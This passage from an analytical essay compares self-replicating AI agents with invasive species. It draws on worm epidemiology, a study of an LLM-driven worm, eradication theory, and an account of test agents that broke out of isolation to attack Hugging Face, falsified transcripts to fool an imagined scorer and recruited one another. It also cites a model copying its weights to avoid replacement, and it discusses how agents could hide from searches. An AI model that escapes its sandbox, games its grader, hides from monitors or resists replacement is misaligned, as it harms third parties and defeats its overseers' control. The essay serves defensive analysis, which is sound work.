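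An outbreak without a front gives much less warning. Suppose an animal spreads outwards in a circle at a steady speed until it occupies half of a region. Halfway through that time, the circle has half its final radius and a quarter of its final area, so the animal occupies an eighth of the region. According to the equation, Code Red had infected only about 600 machines, or 0.17 per cent of the total, halfway through its seven hours.

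Even among animals, a few long journeys can make a species spread much faster than the formula predicts. *Spread of Invading Organisms* (1990), by Andow, Kareiva and colleagues, calculated from field data that the cereal leaf beetle should advance less than 2 kilometres a year in North America. It advanced at least 26, probably because wind or people carried some beetles a long way. Code Red II, an August 2001 worm unrelated to the original Code Red, aimed seven of every eight infection attempts at addresses similar to the infected machine's own. The eighth could go anywhere on the internet, so the worm could start new outbreaks far away and then spread quickly within each network.

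We can't use the speed at which an invasive animal expands its range to estimate how fast agents would spread, and worms show that this is true even for software that can't plan. Barriers still matter, but they are firewalls and separate networks instead of mountains and seas. If a company divides its network into sections with few connections between them, some machines are hard to reach from others, even when they are physically close.

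### A worm that runs a language model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine, look for a weakness and work out how to exploit it, rather than relying on a fixed list of ways to break in. It runs on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor, so no provider could cut off the worm's access to it by closing an account.

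The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, office computers and household devices. They did this 15 times, and each time the worm ran for seven days without human help. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and set up a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The copies made further copies, and the longest chains reached seven generations.

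Most of the worm's 954 attempts across all runs failed. It found the real weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but took control in only 44 per cent of those, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. Once it had control, it set up a working copy 88 per cent of the time, with help from software the researchers had prepared for that step. About 32 per cent of attempts therefore produced a new copy. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gives about 37 per cent because he uses averages that count every machine equally, including easy ones that needed few attempts.

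The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 32 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 85 per cent. The odds were worse on the hardest machines, but each new attempt could take a different approach. By contrast, when Code Red failed on a patched server, a second attempt was certain to fail as well.

Trying many approaches slows the worm down. It needed about five days to reach half of a network of 33 machines, whereas Code Red reached half of 359,000 machines in about seven hours. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the hundreds of language model requests each target required, and they expect the worm to spread faster as hardware and models improve. They also note that the delay gives defenders a better chance to notice and respond.

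The population didn't grow exponentially either. It grew by a roughly constant number of machines per day at first and then slowed, so the additional copies did not speed up the spread as the worm equation predicts. One possible reason is that all copies in the main runs shared one pool of processors outside the test network, because the researchers lacked hardware, so more copies did not add computing power. A network of 33 machines is also too small to show much exponential growth.

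Because of the shared pool, the main runs also did not test whether the worm could run entirely on captured hardware. In separate tests, the worm got the language model and a new copy of itself running on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. This rate is higher than in most of Palisade's experiments, but the tasks and the prepared software differed too much for a fair comparison.

As Guan and colleagues argue, the worm's design has no single point of failure, because surviving copies can carry on and reinfect repaired machines. It would be less robust than that suggests, though, because only five of the 33 machines had a processor that could run the model, and copies on the others had to send their requests to such a machine. If defenders disconnected every infected machine with a suitable processor, the remaining copies could no longer choose their next actions.

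The test network was also easy to spread through. Every machine had at least one weakness, any machine could reach any other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. The worm had no means of hiding, by design, so it left regular traces that network monitoring could have detected. The results show that such a worm can spread among neglected machines, but not that it would survive on a network where someone was trying to remove it.

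Clark expects some agents to end up "carving out their own ecological niches" on the internet, and he thinks people may need to release defensive agents against them, like white blood cells. An organism can keep a niche only if it survives its enemies and competitors there, and the worm in this experiment had no enemies or competitors.

### Does patching one flaw still stop a worm?

According to Guan and colleagues, patching the fixed set of flaws a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. But a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and Code Red, Slammer and Conficker all spread widely even though patches for the flaws they used were already available. An ordinary worm has no other way into a machine once the owner has installed the patch.

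A worm that can use many weaknesses is harder to stop. Suppose a network has ten kinds of weakness, each affecting 5 per cent of machines independently of the others. An ordinary worm that uses one of them can infect 5 per cent of the network, and one patch reduces this to zero. A worm that can use all ten can infect 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If every owner fixed one of the ten weaknesses, 37 per cent of the machines would still be vulnerable.

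Patching would still work if owners did enough of it. With the rates in the earlier example of Levins's model, a population dies out once fewer than a fifth of the machines are vulnerable. In this case, owners would reach that point after fixing six of the ten weaknesses.

Owners may also have less time to patch their machines. Code Red's main outbreak came 23 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it, and Slammer's came about six months after its patch. The language-model worm could read public descriptions of new flaws while it was running. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. If a worm can use a flaw within days of its publication, it will find more unpatched machines.

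### Is the record of worms reassuring?

Boudry thinks computer viruses and worms are evidence of how self-replicating AI agents would fare. Replying to a reader who wondered how well a runaway AI could hide, he called viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". He argued that they have been spreading since the 1980s without taking over the internet or coming close to making civilisation collapse. He expects AI agents to face the same permanent arms race with the security industry.

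This argument is good for four of the five differences. Slammer copied itself far faster than any AI agent could, and Conficker hid on millions of machines, so speed or concealment alone is not enough to predict catastrophe. But the argument, like his remark about parasites, is no reason to expect little harm. NotPetya, a worm that spread in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage.

The record of past worms also partly reflects the choices of the people who wrote them. Slammer did nothing except spread, and Moore and colleagues warned that its effects would probably have been far more severe if it had carried a malicious payload. Code Red and Code Red II were both written to stop on set dates.

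The obvious reply to Boudry is that worms could not adapt. He mentions that they mutate and that some are designed to change their form, but those changes usually make a worm harder to recognise and don't give it new ways into a machine. An agent that can find another way in after the first one fails could keep spreading after a repair that would have stopped an ordinary worm.

But worms have had help from authors who could adapt. Machines infected with Conficker at first checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions. After defenders began to block these addresses, the worm's authors raised the number to 50,000 and added a way for infected machines to update each other directly. The defenders mostly kept up, although two mistakes in March 2009 let the authors reach part of the network again. Boudry's arms race has therefore already included opponents who could plan. But these opponents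 needed weeks or months to write each new version, and they had to send the same version to every machine.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built can adjust to each machine within hours, and nothing in the record since 1988 shows how defenders would cope with that. Defenders can use language models too, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses, but people would still have to allow the repairs. Asghari and colleagues counted nearly a million machines still infected with Conficker six years after a patch was released for the flaw it exploited.

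## What changes when the invader can plan?

The people who wrote the Conficker worm could work out a way round the defenders' blocks, but the worm could not. An agent that runs on a capable language model might be able to, because it can plan, choosing an action for the result it expects and taking into account how people will respond.

Planning lets agents choose targets, wait for a good moment, prepare for countermeasures and coordinate with each other. Each of these abilities weakens a different forecast or control method in invasion biology. People may also be able to dissuade or deter agents that can plan from spreading, which is impossible with a plant such as water hyacinth.

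### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

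The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that the agents under test had noticed each other's traces in a shared software store and began leaving messages there on 8 July. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

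According to OpenAI's technical report, also from August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day that the two events were probably linked.

According to METR's August report, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed an answer key. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Early accounts had described this as a search for the test's answers, including a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets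 for material that would let them pass.

METR used an AI classifier on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records were for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, so Fortune's version may be right about a fair number of the agents. In either version, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, and OpenAI likewise calls the attack a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation.

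### Recruitment is not reproduction

OpenAI had already started the agents that joined the attack, and an aim spread from one to another. British blue tits are a closer comparison than any invasive species. They learned to open the milk bottles on people's doorsteps and drink the cream. In *The Opening of Milk Bottles by Birds* (1949), James Fisher and Robert Hinde traced how the habit spread. The number of tits drinking cream could rise steeply in a town even if its tit population stayed the same.

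Crawley and Tanaka do count a recruited agent as an addition to the population, and they give the Hugging Face incident as an example. This makes sense if one wants to know how much a group of agents can do. To judge whether the group could last, one also has to ask where the additions come from. Ecologists keep the sources apart:

N(t + 1) = N(t) + B + I − D − E

Here B is births, I is immigrants, D is deaths and E is emigrants. The agents on the message board were all immigrants from OpenAI's test runs, which supplied new batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, and activity on the board fell sharply. METR could not determine why they stopped. A population that needs a steady supply of immigrants is not established by Blackburn and colleagues' standard.

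Recruitment can still be dangerous. It is much faster than copying because a recruit already has a model, a computer and a working set-up. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack began quickly took part. Recruitment is limited to agents that somebody else is already running, but there were tens of thousands of these at OpenAI.

UK AISI had a smaller problem in its own cyber tests the same month. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the actions had been distributed at random, they would have affected about 18 runs, so an agent that overstepped once was probably more likely to do so again. The unsanctioned actions were not necessarily attempts to spread.

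### Choosing targets

Climate is one of the best guides to where a species will invade. In *Are There Any Consistent Predictors of Invasion Success?* (2008), Keith Hayes and Simon Barry compared many earlier studies and found that a match between a species' old and new climate or habitat was one of the few consistent predictors of establishment. Matching climates works because seeds land wherever wind, animals or people take them, and survive where conditions suit them. A forecaster mainly needs to know where the species can live and how many seeds will arrive.

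Part of this holds for agents, since planning can't fit a terabyte model onto a TV box. But agents don't have to spread their attempts evenly over the machines that could run them. In the earlier example from Levins's model, the agents died out with 200,000 machines still vulnerable because they tried machines at random. If they could tell in advance which machines were vulnerable and unoccupied, they would occupy nearly all of the 200,000. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because finding vulnerable machines takes time.

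The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought the site held information about their test, not to find somewhere to run. A map of machines they could run on would not have helped a forecaster predict the attack, because the forecaster would have had to know the agents' goal.

Biologists have faced a version of this problem, because people carry many species around and choose where to go. Zebra mussels, for example, travel between North American lakes on boats. *Prediction of Long-Distance Dispersal Using Gravity Models* (Bossenbroek, Kraft and Nekola, 2001) therefore forecasts their spread from where boat owners live and which lakes attract them. Here the boaters do the planning, so the forecast depends on what they want from a lake. The same approach could work for agents if someone knew their aims as well as ecologists know boaters' habits.

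### Waiting

Introduced species can stay scarce for a long time before they spread. Ingo Kowarik found in *Time Lags in Biological Invasions* (1995) that woody plants in Brandenburg took 147 years on average to start spreading. Ecologists look for the cause of such a delay in the plant or its surroundings. For example, trees take years to set seed, and a warmer climate may make new areas habitable. Once the plant is spreading, ecologists can measure its speed and project it forward with some confidence, because the plant will not change its behaviour to suit the circumstances.

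An agent could deliberately delay spreading. It might wait for a public holiday, or until it had enough partners to pass a threshold of the kind Crawley and Tanaka describe. Its past rate of spread would then be a poor guide to how fast it would spread in the next month.

Many desert plants leave part of each year's seed dormant, which protects them if the rains fail. Dormant seeds respond to cues such as rain or smoke, which have accompanied good conditions for thousands of generations. An agent that can plan could instead wait for something that has never happened before, such as the end of a particular company's contract with its security firm.

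The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little patience. They had limited budgets for their tasks, and they went from reading files on the company's servers to running code there in under twelve hours. When they tried to time their actions, they often misjudged. Their own machines sometimes reset without warning. After two large waves of resets, one agent assumed that the next would follow after the same interval and persuaded others to hurry, but no reset came. After Hugging Face had locked the agents out, another agent blamed the error message on an overloaded server and decided to wait until it recovered.

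### Preparing for countermeasures

Pest controllers judge a method by its past results. If traps caught most of the rats last year, they will probably catch most of them this year. These predictions do go out of date. Warfarin came into wide use as a rat poison around 1950, and by 1958 some rats on Scottish farms were resistant to it. But the population became resistant only because the poison killed the susceptible rats, which took years.

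An agent can prepare for a countermeasure it has only read about. *The Next Ecology* suggests that an escaped model could also experiment on variants of itself, as a researcher would, instead of leaving improvement to selection. If it had a copy of the defender's software, it could test variants against it without losing anything when one failed.

An example shows how this affects a fixed success rate. A warehouse has two doors, and its owner has one trap. The trap catches 90 per cent of whatever comes through the door where it stands. Out of habit, the rats use door A on 80 per cent of nights and door B on the rest. If the owner always puts the trap at door A, it catches 72 per cent of the rats (0.8 × 0.9).

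If the rats are replaced by an intruder that has watched the warehouse for a week, it uses door B and the trap never catches it. The owner can do better by tossing a coin every evening to decide where the trap goes. The intruder then faces a 45 per cent chance of capture at either door, and it can't lower that by watching for longer unless it can see where the trap is that night.

| Position of the trap | Rats caught | Intruder caught, if it knows the owner's habits | Intruder caught, if it can see the trap |
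| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always at door A | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss each evening | 45% | 45% | 0% |

The best position for catching rats is therefore useless against the intruder, and choosing a position by a toss, which works best against the intruder, catches fewer rats. The owner also has to keep the result of the toss secret, which would be pointless with rats. Security staff already use randomness in this way against people. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using a program that randomises the times and places of their checkpoints.

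The Hugging Face agents spent days on ways to falsify their own transcripts because they imagined that a scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. OpenAI had never set up such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

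They also got round an existing countermeasure. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the shared software store and tightened the rules for using it. The replacement erased an earlier message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found another way to leave messages. Rats return to a cleared island only if some survived or others arrive. No messages had survived here, but any new agent could have the same idea again. The idea may not have been wholly new, since OpenAI notes that it trained the research model while agents were using such a board.

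### Coordinating

Invasion biologists usually treat each founder's chance of establishing itself as independent, but agents can share their discoveries. Suppose a hundred agents each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a network. If they keep their findings to themselves, one gets in on average. If they share, at least one has a 63 per cent chance of finding a way in, and then all hundred can use it. The average number inside rises from 1 to 63, although no agent has become better at finding a way in.

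Something like this happened at Hugging Face. One agent found working passwords that somebody had left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers disclose files. Another agent confirmed the method and shared it, and hundreds then stopped what they were doing and joined in.

Animals also coordinate. Argentine ants from colonies many kilometres apart in California treat each other as nestmates, and Tsutsui, Suarez and colleagues argued in *Reduced Genetic Variation and the Success of an Invasive Species* (2000) that this lack of aggression helps them reach high densities and displace native ants. But ants coordinate through scents and fairly fixed responses, whereas the agents gave each other assignments. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents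 METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that coordinator.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the other agents. Worker ants also make sacrifices, for a queen who is usually their mother. The agents mostly said they were helping their peers, but the simpler explanation may be that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

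The coordination was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as agreement. Others overwrote each other's work or impersonated each other by accident.

Estimates of how many animals a cull must remove usually treat the animals as interchangeable. That would be a mistake for a group with coordinators, since losing a few of them might matter more than losing many other members. METR's analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, just before the attack wound down. But so many other agents stopped at the same time that nobody can tell how much difference the loss of the coordinators made.

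### Clever birds

A kind of intelligence seems to help animals invade. The best-known evidence is *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005), which compared the outcomes of 645 introductions of 195 bird species around the world with each species' brain size relative to its body size. The analysis accounted for how much effort people had put into each introduction, and for the tendency of related species, and of introductions to the same region, to have similar outcomes.

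Bird species with relatively large brains established themselves more often. Sol and colleagues then looked at how often ornithologists had reported each species doing something new, such as eating an unfamiliar food. The more inventive species also established themselves more often, which suggests that large brains helped through behaviour rather than through some other trait that large-brained birds share.

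Later studies have supported the link in some groups and not in others. Amiel, Tingley and Shine found it in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions, all but Australasia (*Smart Moves*, 2011). In birds, *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* connects relative brain size with the ability to colonise cities. But in 2007 John Drake found no effect of brain size in introduced fishes. *How to behave when marooned*, a 2022 review of animal behaviour on islands, lists a study of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size did not predict which had colonised islands. Those birds flew there by themselves, so the study does not directly test Sol and colleagues' result. Crows may also all be clever enough for brain size to make little difference.

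Brain size may also not be the right thing to measure. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and suggests that neuron counts may explain cognitive ability better. In data on more than 1,200 bird species, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, found larger brains in species that live with more variable conditions, but it is unclear whether the birds evolved large brains after they moved into such places or already had them. A large brain is also not the only way to cope, since *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that some birds that stay in harsh, variable places all year, including grouse, have small brains for their body size.

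So the contrast between planning agents and mindless invaders is too sharp. Still, the birds in Sol and colleagues' data did not choose to go to New Zealand, and their inventiveness helped them with problems they met after arriving. They were more like an agent that tries another way in when the first one fails than one that studies the defenders beforehand. The finding somewhat supports the expectation that more capable models will establish themselves more often, but it is not evidence about the four abilities above.

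### When a planner stays away

The warehouse owner's coin toss lets 55 per cent of the rats through, and they keep coming. It could keep out every planning intruder. Suppose a successful break-in is worth 1 to the intruder and capture costs it L. On average it can expect

0.55 − 0.45L

which is negative if L is more than about 1.2. An intruder that stands to lose twice what it could gain will stay at home, even though it would succeed more often than not. A defence can therefore look weak by the standards of pest control and still work against a planner, provided the planner knows about it and has enough to lose.

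METR found agents that weighed risks in this way. One had devised a trick that might have exposed how the scorer worked. Shortly before finishing, it dropped the idea because it estimated that the trick would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might have more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining the agent's own task. Another agent tried to force its machine to reset and never came back, after which the others warned each other not to repeat the test.

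The imaginary scorer also acted as a deterrent. The agents did not rely on the flags they had worked out illegitimately, because they thought the scorer might disqualify them. But the same expectation led them to Hugging Face to look for a way around the scorer. A threat that blocks one bad option can make a worse one more attractive, a risk that does not arise when setting traps for rats.

Deterrence works poorly on agents that have little to lose. The recruiters on the message board looked for agents that had almost run out of budget or believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. An agent with a thousand copies elsewhere might not mind losing one either. To deter it, defenders would have to make the capture of one copy endanger the rest, for instance by tracing the accounts they share.

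Ethical concerns restrained the agents less than risk did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. METR found that these considerations very rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part.

A planner might also accept a deal. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that if both sides would suffer losses in a fight, some division of the prize is always better for both than fighting. Suppose escaped agents hold computers worth 100 to either side and have a 20 per cent chance of keeping them in a fight, which would also inflict losses of 10 on each side. The agents can expect 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, and the owners 80 − 10 = 70. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that leaves the agents with computers worth between 10 and 30.

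Two of Fearon's reasons why people fight anyway could also prevent a deal between agents and owners. Each side hides its strength, and neither can commit itself to keeping a deal. Agents that kept 20 per cent of the computers could use them to multiply and then demand more. The owners could promise to leave the agents alone and switch them off a week later. Copying makes the problem worse, because the balance of strength could change within days. METR saw a few agents trade favours, but those agents had similar aims and could not threaten one another.

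### Why would an agent copy itself at all?

Starlings breed because they descend from birds that bred. Selection might eventually produce agents that copy themselves for the same reason, but the first ones would need a different reason, most obviously an instruction. In Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments, the researchers told the agents to replicate, and Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread. These experiments show what agents can do when instructed, and a criminal could give the same instructions as easily as a researcher.

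Alternatively, an agent may copy itself because this helps it achieve another goal. Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot cannot win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would also improve its play. Copies on other machines would help with both, so Omohundro expected the robot to break into other computers and copy itself there unless its designers took special precautions.

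Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He added that the survival of any particular copy may matter little to software that can easily duplicate itself, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. On this view, an agent would set up a different model with the same goal as readily as copy itself, if that model were cheaper to run or easier to obtain.

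The argument gives an agent a reason to copy itself, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it stays where it is. A copy elsewhere would raise this to 95 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone notices the attempt and shuts everything down. Trying would therefore lower the agent's overall chance to 76 per cent (0.8 × 95). If an agent has only a 5 per cent chance and a copy might raise it to 30 per cent, the same risk is worth taking, because its overall chance rises to 24 per cent (0.8 × 30). The motive is thus strongest in agents whose tasks are nearly hopeless. In METR's account, the agents that began to look for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

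The agent's goal must also extend beyond the test. A copy on a server in Finland would not improve an agent's score on ExploitGym unless the copy could help the original before the run ended. And the argument assumes that the agent consistently picks whatever serves its goal, which is only roughly true of language models.

In staged tests, models have tried to copy themselves as a means to an end. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024), Apollo Research gave models a goal, told them to pursue it at all costs, and left them files showing that a new model with a different goal was about to replace them. In some runs, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy what it took to be its own weights onto the new model's server, though nobody had told it to copy anything. The weights were fake, and the researchers had supplied the strong goal, the threat and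 the opportunity.

The agents at Hugging Face acquired passwords, computing power and recruits because these seemed useful for passing a test, the kind of behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Nobody had staged a threat or told the agents to pursue their goal at all costs. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents will seek resources and allies without being told to, but not that they will copy themselves.

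## Can agents that hide be found and eradicated?

An agent that expects people to shut it down has a reason to hide. Many animals and plants are hard to find too, and biologists have learned a good deal about removing the last few in a population, but they succeed mostly on islands. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* in the mid-1990s, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, despite many large attempts.

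### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien define eradication as permanently removing every wild population from an area by a fixed date, so an operation that kills 99 per cent of the population and then stops has failed. Eradication is possible only if no new animals arrive, every animal able to breed is at risk of removal, and people can remove animals faster than the population replaces them, however few are left. Bomford and O'Brien also published these conditions in a journal article in 1995.

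Eradicating a population requires removing its members faster than they multiply. Feral goats can increase by 75 per cent a year when hunters thin them out, so an annual cull has to take more than 43 per cent of the herd (0.75/1.75) to reduce its size. A population of agents that doubled every day would grow 128-fold in a week. Each weekly search would have to remove more than 99 per cent of the agents to reduce their number, but each daily search would only have to remove more than half. How often defenders search therefore matters far more for agents than for goats.

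The last few animals also take the most effort to remove. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers about 29 square kilometres, hunters spent 1,000 days finding the last goat. The campaign took 12 years, long enough for the survivors to learn to avoid hunters and dogs. As the vegetation recovered, the better-fed goats doubled their birth rate.

Agents could be easier to eradicate than invasive species in this respect, because a program that checks every machine on a network does the same amount of work whether it finds a thousand agents or one. Finding the last agent need not take more work than finding the first, provided that the defenders know what to look for and can look everywhere.

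Eradication teams often can't search everywhere. Bomford and O'Brien recommend laws that let control staff onto private land, because if one landowner refuses access, the animals left there can restart the population. Similar powers exist for computers. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a court order to delete malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. But such an order doesn't cover routers abroad, and agents can cross several borders within hours, as they did in Palisade's test.

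### Why large infestations are harder to remove

In the conference collection *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn compared 53 infestations of newly arrived weeds that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate. The department counts a weed as eradicated if nobody finds a plant for three years in a row.

| Area when first surveyed | Eradicated | Still in progress | Average work per eradication |
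| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 180 hours |
| 1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 hours |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | None completed |

Crews had already spent an average of about 43,000 hours on each of the four largest infestations, or roughly $4 million apiece at Rejmánek and Pitcairn's rate of $96 an hour. Some of the unfinished projects may have succeeded later, so the table probably understates the final success rate.

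These areas include all the ground over which the weed was scattered, because crews had to survey all of it. In each of the three successful eradications above 100 hectares, the patches that needed treatment totaled less than one hectare. A wide but sparse infestation can therefore sometimes be removed, if someone can afford to search it.

The cause of this pattern also applies to agents, since defenders have to search wherever the agents might be. Area corresponds to the number of machines that someone has to check. Weeds usually start in one patch and spread outwards, so a young infestation covers little ground. Agents don't spread along a front, so even a young population could resemble a sparse weed scattered over a thousand hectares.

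### The brown tree snake

The brown tree snake, a thin, nocturnal climber, reached Guam shortly after the Second World War. Gordon Rodda and colleagues report in *Turning the Tide* that the island has since lost 10 of its 13 native forest bird species, most of them probably because of the snake.

Rodda's team had cleared two fenced one-hectare plots of snakes, partly by searching by eye. Wildlife officials then fenced 23 hectares of forest and relied on traps. On average, traps on Guam catch about 12.5 per cent of the snakes present each night. At that rate, trapping would reduce a hundred snakes to one in about 35 nights. But after four years of almost continuous trapping, the officials were still catching as many as seven snakes a week.

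Seven of the 78 snakes that researchers marked and released outside the fence later turned up inside it. The traps caught no snakes shorter than about 60 centimetres, and Rodda and colleagues suspect that adults may ignore the bait while breeding. If ten of a hundred snakes never enter a trap, those ten will remain however long the trapping lasts, even if the average catch rate is high at the start.

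*Modelling detection probabilities to evaluate management and control tools*, a study of the same species, therefore recommends planning an eradication around the individual that people are least likely to remove. The researchers searched by eye for 117 snakes in a five-hectare enclosure. One search had a 7 per cent chance of finding a given snake on average, and 18 per cent at best.

This advice applies to agents too. A company that detects nine out of ten agents within an hour has not shown that it can remove the tenth, which may be running on a kind of machine its software doesn't check.

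### What a failed search can tell us

Nobody can prove that an area is free of snakes, because a search may miss them. *Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) calls the idea of being sure "fanciful". Managers can instead calculate how likely it is that an invasive species is still there.

Let p be the chance that the population was present before the search, and d the detectability, the chance that one search finds it if it is there. The chance that a population is present and survives n independent searches without anyone noticing is p(1 − d)ⁿ. The searches also find nothing if the population is absent, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is still there after n failed searches is

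p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The table assumes even odds beforehand (p = 0.5). The two middle rows use the brown tree snake figures and apply to a single surviving snake.

| Detectability | Chance it is still there after ten failed searches | Failed searches needed to get below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 18% | 12% | 15 |
| 7% | 33% | 41 |
| 3% | 42% | 97 |

Ten failed searches are strong evidence of absence if each search has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a target that is present. If that chance is only 3 per cent, the same ten failures are very weak evidence, lowering the probability of presence only from 50 to 42 per cent.

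The result also depends on p. *Quantitative Decision Support for Eradication* (Gormley, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) suggests estimating it from similar campaigns, expert opinion or simulations, and starting near even odds if none are available. There are no similar campaigns against self-replicating AI agents, so even odds are a reasonable start. New Zealand declares an area's wildlife free of bovine tuberculosis once the chance of freedom reaches 95 per cent. About one declaration in twenty could be wrong, which officials accept because further searches would cost more than the occasional mistake.

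Regan and colleagues' rule for this trade-off is to stop searching when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected benefit. If each search costs $1,000 and finding the survivors would prevent $1 million in damage, another search is worth its cost as long as the chance that the population is present, multiplied by its detectability, is more than one in a thousand. At 30 per cent detectability, the manager should stop after 16 failed searches, when there is a 0.3 per cent chance that the population is still there. At 3 per cent detectability, the manager should stop after 111 failed searches, when that chance is about 3 per cent. If detectability were only 0.1 per cent, even the first search would cost more than it was worth.

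An agent can therefore escape eradication by being hard enough to find that a sensible defender would give up, even if finding it is possible. Developing a better search method might help the defender far more than repeating a poor one.

### Detectability that responds to the search

Ecologists usually assume they can measure detectability and then rely on the measurement. In *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population*, Cacho, Hester and Spring (2007) treat detectability as dependent on the searcher's ability, the organism's biology and the surroundings. Training can improve searchers' ability. *Designing biosurveillance using target analysis for a cryptic invasive species* reports that people continuously trained to look for brown tree snakes found twice as many well-hidden reptiles as untrained people.

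The snakes did not get better at hiding as the searchers improved. Some animals do respond to searchers, as the goats on Raoul Island did, but only after people have hunted them. An agent that plans could adapt to a new detection method before anyone deployed it, so tests might overstate how often the method would find agents in practice.

A defender who doesn't know whether an agent is hiding also learns less from a failed search. Suppose a population has an even chance of being present and, if present, its detectability is equally likely to be 30 per cent or 3 per cent. After ten failed searches, the chance that it is still there is about 28 per cent. Using the average detectability of 16.5 per cent in the formula gives only 14 per cent. That figure is too low because a population that has survived ten searches is almost certainly the kind that is hard to find.

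Failed searches are even weaker evidence of absence if the method in use can't find the harder kind of population at all. For example, a defender might start with a 50 per cent chance that there is no population, a 25 per cent chance of one that the search can find, and a 25 per cent chance of one that it can't. Repeated failed searches eventually rule out the population that can be found, but the other two possibilities stay in the ratio of two to one. The chance that a population exists therefore never falls below a third, however many searches fail.

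Gormley and colleagues describe the same problem with traps. Managers often plot the catch per trap against the total caught so far. The line slopes down as the population shrinks, and the animals should be gone when it reaches zero. But the catch also falls to zero if the remaining animals avoid traps. Gormley and colleagues therefore recommend adding a second method, such as cameras or dogs. For agents, defenders could compare what security software detects with a separate measurement, such as network traffic or electricity bills.

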